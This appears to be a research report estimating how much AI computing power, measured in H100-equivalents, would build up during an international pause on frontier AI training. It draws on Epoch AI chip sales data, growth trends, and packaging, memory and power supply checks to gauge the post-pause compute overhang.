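# How much computing power would accumulate during a pause in AI training

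## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

A training pause halts the training of AI models above a set size or capability. Researchers and campaigners have proposed pauses to gain time for work on keeping advanced AI under control and for governments to prepare for its effects. The more detailed proposals take the form of an international agreement, and no such agreement is in force.

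A pause in AI training would not by itself stop production of the chips used for training. If factories kept making them, the world's supply of computing power would keep growing during the pause, and developers could use more of it to train their first new model afterward than they had used for any earlier model. How much more would depend on how fast new chips arrived, how long the pause lasted, and how many chips developers could divert from other work.

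### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run examples through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time so that its output improves. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to work out an answer or the next step of a task. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

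Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power either one uses. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP.

The same chips can both train and run AI models, because the two jobs use such similar arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, describes AI chips as processors specialised for the massive parallel arithmetic that both jobs require. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100. Google's eighth generation of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), announced in April 2026, comes in one design for training, with more raw computing speed, and another for inference, with faster access to memory. Each design is more efficient at its own job, but Amin Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation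 TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google Cloud describes both as supporting the full AI lifecycle. A chip used to serve customers during a pause could therefore join a training run afterwards, provided that the data center has fast enough links between its chips to make them work as one machine.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of all units sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity. Most of these companies have no chip factories and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

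Producing an AI chip can involve several companies. For its TPU, Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). TSMC's customers are competing for its production lines, and its executives have repeatedly said that demand outpaces supply (Axios, *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*, 2026).

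Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, mostly on chips that they rent from cloud companies. A rule that forbade these developers to start a larger training run would not directly limit TSMC's chip production.

### Three kinds of pause

Proposals for a pause differ widely in how they would affect computing power. The mildest kind caps training and restricts nothing else. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes roughly this kind of limit, an upper bound on the compute used to train one AI. Finke expects that companies could still deploy systems at least as powerful as today's. He also notes that models under the cap would keep improving through better training data and algorithms.

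A second kind of pause tries to close that gap by restricting research, inference or both. The most developed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation. At its peak rate of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, a single H100 would need some 16 years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but ten thousand of them would need about 14 hours. These times are calculated from the peak rate, and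 real training runs fall well short of it.

The same draft would prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities. The stated reason is that a limit on compute alone would become less effective over time, since the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held through two years of unrestricted research, a training run of fixed size would achieve what had taken nine times as many operations when the pause began.

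Even this much stricter design leaves most chips working. Existing models would stay in service, and the draft provides for tracking new chips but not for limiting their number. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones, since the same hardware does both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which discusses how to police the research ban, also assumes that developers could keep serving their existing models.

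Scher and colleagues think limits on inference, as well as training, would be necessary only if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI research. They expect inference limits to require more invasive enforcement. They also concede that if the chips were left in place, a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If the signatories instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

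Only the third kind of pause affects the number of chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a compute threshold. They would build limits into the hardware, track chips from factory to user, and back both measures with legal controls, including export restrictions and quotas on chip production. Such a quota, or production cap, limits how much AI computing power companies may manufacture per year.

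The estimates below take the first kind of pause as their base case, one that stops only the training of more capable models. This kind limits the buildup of computing power least, so it shows the problem at its largest. A ban on research would mainly change how much developers could achieve with a given amount of compute when training resumes, while a production cap would change how much compute they had.

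### Counting computing power

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean anything. Epoch AI therefore converts them all to a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. The method, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets it out, is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divide by the figure for one H100, and multiply by the number of chips. ("8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. Developers now widely use this rather coarse format because it is fast.)

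Google's TPUv7, for instance, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. It takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match one H100, so one million of them count as about 670,000 H100e.

H100e is a rough unit. It is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can diverge from them. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. A November 2026 analysis by Jason Li on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. A figure in H100e can therefore miss much of what newer chips add. It is still the best unit available for adding up different makers' chips, and operations per second remain the most useful single measure of what a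 chip can do.

This report uses three quantities measured in this unit. The stock is all the AI computing power that chip companies have sold up to a given date. Output is the amount they sell per quarter or year. The stockpile is the part of the stock added during a pause, whether it sits idle or runs existing models.

Suppose, using invented numbers far smaller than the real ones, that the world's stock of computing power is 1,000 H100e on the day a pause begins and that chipmakers produce another 200 H100e per quarter. If output stays flat, a six-quarter pause adds a stockpile of 1,200, bringing the stock to 2,200. If output instead rises by 50 each quarter, as chipmakers expand their plants and bring out faster designs, the quarterly additions are 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 and 450. The stockpile is then 1,950 and the final stock is 2,950, most of it produced after the pause began.

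### Where the stockpile would be

Most of the chips stockpiled during a pause would be running in data centers. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars earns nothing in storage, and under a training-only pause its owner could use it immediately for inference, research or smaller training jobs that remained legal. Epoch AI mentions that chips do sit in warehouses when there is not enough electricity to run them.

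There is always some delay, called the deployment lag, between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock was roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if the lag is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. On those figures, between a fifth and two fifths of all the computing power ever sold was not yet running. That share is so large because sales were growing fast, so the newest chips made up much of the total. In the invented example, a lag of one quarter would mean that the last 450 H100e had not yet been installed when the pause ended.

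The chips already in operation have many uses besides training leading models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute for research, training and inference combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. These figures measure the compute that developers use, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes from the compute they own.

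Chips stockpiled during a pause would probably go to the same range of uses, with more of them going to inference. To train a much larger model when training resumes, a developer would have to take chips away from paying customers or outbid other users for them.

### The overhang worry

The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the common objection to a pause. In its example, a worldwide ban stops progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely, but hardware keeps improving during the ban. As soon as the ban ends, developers can train new systems with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise extremely fast, perhaps in a single leap, until they are back on their old trend. People who worry about this think the leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers and governments would have less time to respond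 at each stage.

The compute behind such a leap is usually called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word for how far the leading laboratories could raise capabilities in a short time, mainly through larger training runs, if nothing held them back. Here it means, slightly more narrowly, the compute that developers could quickly switch to training larger models once a pause ends. This differs from the stockpile, because much of the stockpile might stay with its existing users, and developers might also use chips that were in service before the pause began.

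For the leap to happen, the limit has to end suddenly and developers have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts contrasts this with a simpler possibility, in which progress resumes at its old speed and a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind. Finke envisions a ceiling that rises in steps, which would release the extra compute gradually. But if an agreement had a fixed expiry date and developers were confident it wouldn't be renewed, they could spend the last months preparing.

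Estimating the jump in computing power between the last model before a pause and the first ones after it requires four quantities. The most basic is output, which together with the length of the pause determines the stockpile. The second is the share of the stock that one training run could use. Suppose, in the invented example, that the last model before the pause used a tenth of the stock, or 100 H100e. If the first model afterwards used a tenth of the larger stock, it would have 295 H100e, about three times as much. If its developer managed to gather 30% of the stock, it would have 885, nearly nine times as much. Both comparisons assume training runs of equal length.

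The third quantity is the effect on capability. Tripling the compute does not make a model three times as good, and developers who have never attempted a run of that size might waste some of the compute.

If a production cap had held output to half its level in every quarter of the example, the stockpile would have been 975 and the final stock 1,975. A training run using a tenth of that stock would have had about twice the compute of the last model before the pause, instead of three times. The cap would have cut the final stock by less than half because that stock includes the chips sold before the pause.

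## What sales records show about yearly chip output

Yearly chip output is better documented than the other quantities needed to estimate the jump after a pause, but nobody counts it directly. Most chip companies keep their unit sales private, but those listed on a stock exchange must report revenue. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips sold in its AI Chip Sales dataset, which covers six designers. Its figures add up to nearly 14 million H100e sold in 2025. If growth has continued at its recent rate, companies will have sold around 34 million in 2026, as calculated below.

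### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI computing power than all other designers combined and discloses the most about those sales, so it is the clearest example of how to estimate chip output from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's quarterly "compute" revenue, which excludes most of the cables and switches that connect chips because Nvidia reports those separately as networking. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next year, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

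The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia has sold three generations since 2022: the A100, then Hopper (the H100, the H200 and weaker versions for China), then Blackwell (mainly the B200 and B300). Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown, but its executives give many details when they present quarterly results. For instance, in the quarter that ended in January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, about a third of data center revenue. The next quarter, it made up almost 70% of compute revenue.

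Dividing each model's revenue by its price gives the number of chips. Nvidia doesn't publish prices either, so the researchers collect them from press reports and analysts. They use $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2025, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in its usual configuration. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of that revenue pays for other components, but the price ranges are wide enough to allow for this.

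The last step converts each model's count to H100e. A B200 counts as about 2.5.

For example, at $37,000 a chip, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue corresponds to about 297,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e. Nvidia's fiscal quarter began at the end of October 2024, so about seven tenths of it fell in 2024. If sales ran at a steady rate, as Epoch AI assumes when it converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, Nvidia sold about 212,000 Blackwell chips before the end of December. The dataset has 201,000. A small gap is expected because this calculation uses a single price and Epoch's model uses a range.

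### Checking the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells through October, not counting sales to China. Each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and Huang was counting those, so his figure equals 3 million Blackwell chips. For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

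The model overestimates Hopper by about 8% and underestimates Blackwell by about 15%. These errors don't cancel, because a Blackwell counts for 2.5 times as much as a Hopper. In H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million, while Huang's figures imply 11.6 million, so the model is about 7% low by this calculation. The researchers say they may have credited Hopper with revenue that belonged to Blackwell, set Blackwell prices slightly too high, or given too little weight to the cheaper Blackwell variants.

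Estimates of Hopper revenue are also hard to reconcile. Huang put it at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. The researchers divided up Nvidia's revenue and attributed about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean either a price nearer $30,000 or more chips. Rounding and server components could each explain part of the difference.

The Hopper estimate matches Nvidia's figure closely partly because the researchers adjusted their price assumptions to fit it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, they found a bug in January 2026 that had made their code use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly and ended with almost the same count as before. The adjustment was reasonable, but it means the match isn't an independent test of those prices. The Blackwell count, which is still off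 by 15%, is a better guide to how wrong the method can be.

### Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon

Google pays Broadcom for its TPUs, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up about 65% of this revenue in one quarter. If that share held for the whole year, custom chips brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google.

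TPUs have no market price to divide this spending by, so the researchers estimate one. They add up the cost of each TPU's silicon, memory, packaging, and assembly, then add Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, and if Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit, Google pays around $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to that figure, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. If that firm were right, the same spending would have bought 50% more TPUv7s.

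The estimate for Google also depends heavily on when production moved from one design to the next. A TPUv6e counts for almost five times as many H100e as a TPUv5e, and Broadcom's suppliers appear to switch quickly between designs. In January 2026 the researchers changed their estimated dates for several of the switches, mostly to earlier ones, and revised their assumptions about Broadcom's margins. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total computing power by 36%.

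AMD reports sales of its AI chips together with those of its ordinary server processors. It has said that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters the researchers have to estimate the split. They think AI chips accounted for 25% to 40% of AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2025. This uncertainty has little effect on the world total because AMD supplies only about 5% of it.

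Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei, so it relies on other analysts' estimates. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip, estimates of 2025 production range from about 300,000 (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of an older model, together equal to 530,000 H100e. It spread these evenly over the year, so the quarterly figures for Huawei give no information about timing. The sixth designer, Cambricon, is also Chinese but publishes unit sales. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, equal to under 30,000 H100e.

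The evidence is weakest for Amazon, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centers and rents them out, mainly to Anthropic, so there are no chip sales to look up. The first estimate relied instead on satellite images and company statements, which suggested that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get a total, the researchers had to estimate what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using. They published a figure of 2.5 million.

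In February 2026 Amazon announced that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and the following month the researchers cut their estimate to match. The announcement establishes the total fairly well, although "landed" could mean either delivered or running. The quarterly breakdown is still rough and relies largely on one chart from SemiAnalysis. When the researchers wrote up the new figure in February, they left out the next chip, Trainium3, because they had so little information about it. An old Morgan Stanley forecast had put its 2025 production at about 180,000.

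### Output in 2025 and 2026

The table gives output in millions of H100e. Figures with an asterisk are this report's own calculations, and a dash means no separate estimate is given.

| Quarter | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.15* | 0.16 | 0.13 | 2.6* |
| Q2 2025 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.15* | 0.11 | 0.13 | 2.9* |
| Q3 2025 | 2.37 | 0.80 | 0.22* | 0.20 | 0.13 | 3.7* |
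| Q4 2025 | 3.0 | 0.85* | 0.22* | – | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Q1 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 6.5* |
| Q2 2026 | – | 1.0 | – | – | – | 7.3* |
| Q3 2026 | – | 2.0 | – | – | – | 9.3* |
| Q4 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 11* |

The figures for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei in the first three quarters of 2025 come from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's dataset. Amazon's numbers were cut after that version, which gave quarterly totals of 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million. The Amazon column uses the revised count of about 450,000 Trainium2 chips in the first half of the year and 650,000 in the second. Each half's count is split evenly between its two quarters, and 1.5 chips are counted as one H100e.

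The fourth-quarter figure is less exact because the January version covers Nvidia's sales only to 26 October and Google's only to 2 November. Extrapolating those few weeks to the whole quarter, and keeping AMD at its level from the previous quarter, gives about 4 million H100e. Output was rising quickly at the time, so the fuller figure of 4.5 million is believable. Nvidia supplied close to two thirds of that 4.5 million. The year's total is then 13.7 million. Adding the roughly 6.7 million sold from 2022 to 2024 gives a stock of a little over 20 million, in line with Epoch AI's cumulative total of about 20 million.

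The totals for 2026 assume that each quarter's output was 2.5 times that of the same quarter a year earlier. Josh You reports this growth rate for the period since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The four quarters add up to about 34 million H100e, with the last at an annual rate of roughly 45 million. Output in any single quarter can differ a good deal from a smooth trend, so the figure for the end of 2026 is the least certain.

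Google's 2026 figures have a firmer basis. You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and their computing power doubled because the newer chips were stronger. (Broadcom's accounting quarters run about two months ahead of the calendar, so these figures may belong slightly earlier than their place in the table.)

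Google's output was about 2.5 times what it had been a year earlier, the same growth as the general trend. The number of TPUs rose only from about 780,000 to 800,000, so nearly all of the growth came from faster chips, each worth 2.5 H100e on average instead of one.

Another calculation supports the totals for 2026. Jason Li's November 2026 analysis found that the world's 8-bit compute had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If this refers to the whole stock, and to the year that ended with the third quarter of 2026, it implies a rise from about 16 million H100e to 41 million, compared with about 43 million implied by the table. The agreement shows only that the assumed growth rate is consistent with Epoch's other published results, because both figures depend on the same sales estimates and an error in those would affect them equally.

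### Why the growth estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, or doubled every seven months. By October its headline figure was 2.5 times a year, or doubling every nine months. Over a two-year pause, output would grow about 11-fold at the earlier rate and about 6-fold at the later one.

Most of the change comes from the choice of starting date. The older estimate came from fitting one constant growth rate to all the quarters since the beginning of 2022, including the exceptional year after the release of ChatGPT, when Nvidia had just begun to sell the H100 and demand for it was enormous. Output rose nearly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. It has not grown that fast since. In the same version of the data, output in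 the first three quarters of 2025 was 2.9, 2.7 and 2.9 times what it was in the same quarters of 2024.

Another problem with the longer series is that some of its growth came from wider coverage. It covers Nvidia from the start of 2022 and Google from late that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the start of 2024. In the first quarter of 2024, these last three account for 232,000 of 925,000 H100e, or 25%, and for nearly 60% of the apparent rise over the previous quarter. The researchers considered the effect minor because they put the three companies' share of production at less than 10% when the series added them, but their own data suggest a larger share. A trend that begins in 2024 avoids this problem and excludes the surge of 2023, so 2.5 is the better rate to carry forward.

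Growth may have slowed further since then. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown in the data, but it is not statistically significant, and Epoch suggests it could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has recently started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

The move to Blackwell, Nvidia's previous change of generation, suggests what Rubin could do. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell came in, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold rose by only 14%, but the computing power of those chips doubled. The B300, which followed the B200 in mid-2025, has the same H100e rating as the B200. Since customers moved to Blackwell, growth in Nvidia's H100e output has therefore depended mostly on selling more chips. Rubin should increase the speed per chip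 again.

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is an average over a period that already includes one change of chip generation, so adding a rise from Rubin on top of it would be a mistake. Strong early output of Rubin chips might only make up for the lull before them. Growth much faster than 2.5 times a year, sustained for several quarters after Rubin reached full production, would justify raising the estimate.

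Other designers release new chips on their own schedules, which smooths the total somewhat. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that Broadcom's doubling of TPU shipments in one quarter contributed to the growth of 2.5 times a year. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said that Google's latest design, the TPU 8i, performs at least as well as Rubin, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments began in the quarter that ended in the summer of 2026. Broadcom's comparison with a rival's chip deserves some scepticism, but it suggests that TPU output will keep rising through faster chips as well as larger numbers. Broadcom also told investors to expect $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its next quarter, up from $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

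### How far off the totals could be

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for a given chip in a given quarter run from the central estimate divided by about 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.5, so an estimate of 300,000 would typically have a range of 200,000 to 450,000. Nvidia's ranges are narrower. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate is 1.37 million H100e, with a range of 1.16 to 1.61 million. Many of the widest ranges are for chips that were being phased out, such as the TPUv5p, which could have contributed from 4,000 to 25,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2025.

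The total is more reliable than most of its parts, because errors in different directions offset each other. If every estimate for the third quarter of 2025 were wrong in the same direction, with each chip at the bottom of its range or each at the top, total output would have been 3.1 million or 4.5 million H100e, compared with the central estimate of 3.7 million. This deliberately pessimistic calculation gives an error of about 20% either way. It takes Amazon's revised figure as correct, since Epoch's data has no range for it, and ignores designers outside the dataset.

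Past revisions also show how much the estimates can change. A 36% increase for TPUs added about 0.8 million H100e to the estimated world stock. Two months later, a cut in Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million removed about 0.7 million. Each correction was large for the company concerned and amounted to about 4% of the world's stock, and by luck they nearly cancelled. An earlier model for Amazon, based on data centers alone, gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips, and the eventual figure of 1.4 million was very near the bottom of that range.

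The dataset leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and some startups, as well as Nvidia's graphics cards for gamers. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It admits that its research on most of these companies has been fairly shallow, but argues that anyone selling on the scale of AMD would be hard to overlook. What is known about the companies is consistent with this estimate. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but wrote off $361 million in related inventory halfway through the year.

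The share of output missing from the table is probably rising. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in the same quarter as the TPU 8i, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Broadcom is increasing production for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew 3.2-fold from a year earlier, while the computing power of its TPU shipments grew about 2.5-fold. Higher prices and networking equipment could explain the difference, but chips for customers other than Google may well be part of it. If so, the table understates output somewhat more for 2026 than for 2025.

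These errors and omissions leave the 2025 total of 13.7 million H100e uncertain by perhaps a fifth. It is more likely too low than too high, because Nvidia's own disclosure points to an undercount and the total omits some chip designers. The 2026 figure of 34 million has the same weaknesses and also depends on an uncertain growth rate.

### Does H100e measure the right thing?

All of these figures count only 8-bit operations per second, so they leave out other differences between chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet both count as exactly one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 and probably costs 10% to 20% more, but it counts as the same number of H100e. Nvidia designed another Hopper chip, the H20, to comply with US limits on exports to China. It performs only 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but Chinese buyers still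 paid about $12,000 for it, or some $80,000 per H100e, almost three times the price of an H100. The price partly reflects scarcity, since the buyers had few alternatives, but they were evidently also paying for features other than operations per second.

Buyers also seem to have been paying for faster memory and better connections between chips, both of which matter for inference. To produce each small piece of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can easily spend more time waiting for them than calculating. A large model also has to be split across many chips, which must exchange results at every step. A chip with faster memory and better connections can therefore serve more users even if its arithmetic is no faster.

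*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Applying the index to the chip sales data, as in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. The ratio of these figures implies that the average H100e could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. The index models one kind of use, and running agents is demanding, so other kinds of inference may have gained less.

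How well H100e measures the computing power available for training depends on the training method. When a model learns from a large body of existing text, the chips can process many passages at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy, so the H100e count is a reasonable guide. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those attempts is inference, so measuring a stockpile in H100e would understate what the newest chips add to this kind of training. The understatement would be less than a factor of 1.8, because the chips also have to update the model's weights after each round of attempts.

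## Checks from components, electricity and installed chips

Epoch AI calculates its sales counts from revenue and prices, so a wrong price would affect every estimate based on them. Researchers can check these counts by estimating the world's supply of the scarce parts, electricity and data center space that AI chips need. These supply estimates also give some evidence of how many chips are running, which sales records cannot show.

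### Packaging and memory

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, a rectangle of silicon that TSMC cuts from a larger disc called a wafer. To supply the die with data, TSMC mounts it next to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a shared base that connects them. The industry calls this step advanced packaging, and nearly all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's version, CoWoS. When packaging fails, the die and the memory attached to it go to waste.

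Epoch AI calculated how many of these parts the chips in its sales data would have required and compared the result with world supply. In 2025, the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity and about 90% of the world's HBM by value. They used only about 10% of advanced logic capacity, and Apple probably used more of TSMC's newest type of wafer than all four companies combined. Packaging and memory therefore limited output in 2025, while TSMC could have made many more logic dies.

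The tightest supply constraint shifted from packaging to HBM during the year. AI chips took 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter, then between 83% and 86% as TSMC opened new lines. Their share of HBM rose to 97% by the fourth quarter, partly because newer chips carry more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than three times as much as an H100.

These shares limit how far the sales counts can be wrong. The counts probably don't exceed what the supply of parts allowed. Epoch AI puts the chance that they imply more HBM than existed in 2025 at about 5%, and the chance that they imply more packaging than existed near zero. The counts also can't be far too low, because even with all the HBM in the world, the four companies could have made only about 11% more chips than Epoch AI estimates. The 7% shortfall in the Nvidia count fits within that margin, which is approximate because the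 supply figures are estimates too.

Packaging capacity is a weaker check against overcounting, because TSMC may not have used all of it. The best evidence against overcounting is that other analysts estimate similar numbers of packaging wafers. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan estimates 52,000. For Google, Epoch AI estimates 81,000, Global Semi Research about 80,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom designed for other customers.

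Industry reports put TSMC's packaging capacity at roughly 70,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 and 100,000 at the end. If capacity rises steadily, that gives about 1.02 million wafers for the year, 58% more than in 2025. The sales trend implies that output would rise about 2.5-fold, to 34 million H100e. For both figures to be right, each wafer would need to carry nearly 60% more computing power than in 2025 if AI chips keep the same share of packaging, or just under 40% more if they take all of it. A rise of that size is plausible, since Nvidia and Google were still selling many slower chips in early 2025. But faster chips often need larger packages, so fewer fit on a wafer.

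Memory may be the tighter limit. The HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. If it doubled again in 2026 and AI chip designers bought all of it, they could make about 30 million H100e, assuming memory per unit of computing power stayed the same. This estimate is crude because the market's dollar value also grows when prices rise, and because designers can change the amount of memory per H100e. The B300 has about 115 gigabytes per H100e and the B200 has 77, and a later chip with faster arithmetic and no extra memory would lower the ratio again. An output of 34 million H100e is therefore possible, but probably near the most that suppliers could support.

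The capacity figures stop at the end of 2026, so they don't give a firm upper limit for 2027. If TSMC then stopped expanding its packaging lines, output would stay near its late-2026 rate of about 45 million H100e a year, apart from any gains from faster chips. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would mean about 85 million, which would almost certainly require more packaging capacity and memory as well as better chip designs.

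### Electricity

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts (kW) for each H100e. Epoch AI's notes on chip users explain that it made the conversion by dividing capacity by the power each type of chip needs once it is in a data center. The 1.1 kW therefore reflects engineering specifications and a guess at OpenAI's mix of chips, not measured power use. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill gives a broadly similar amount of compute.

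The largest sites suggest a slightly lower figure. The first two columns of numbers below are from Epoch AI, and the last is calculated from them. IT power means the electricity used by the computers, excluding cooling.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Thousand H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818 | 1.27 |
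| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 824 | 1,019 | 0.81 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770 | 0.88 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 0.83 |

The average is 0.91 kW per H100e. New Carlisle, which runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, needs the most, and the four sites that mainly use Nvidia chips need similar amounts. Newer designs do more computing with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Those rates imply that the power needed per H100e at the largest sites falls by about 30% a year.

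The 34 million H100e of 2026 would need 31 to 37 GW of IT power, at 0.9 to 1.1 kW each. Cooling and other equipment add about 30% at the sites Epoch AI follows, which would bring the total to 40 to 49 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI puts New York State's peak electricity demand at around 31 GW.

It is hard to establish whether data centers are adding that much. The closest thing to a direct count is a survey by Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, building permits and company announcements to find AI data centers. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's power from the cooling units and fans on and around its buildings. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Most sites' estimates can't be confirmed this way, and Epoch AI expects about 80%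 of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

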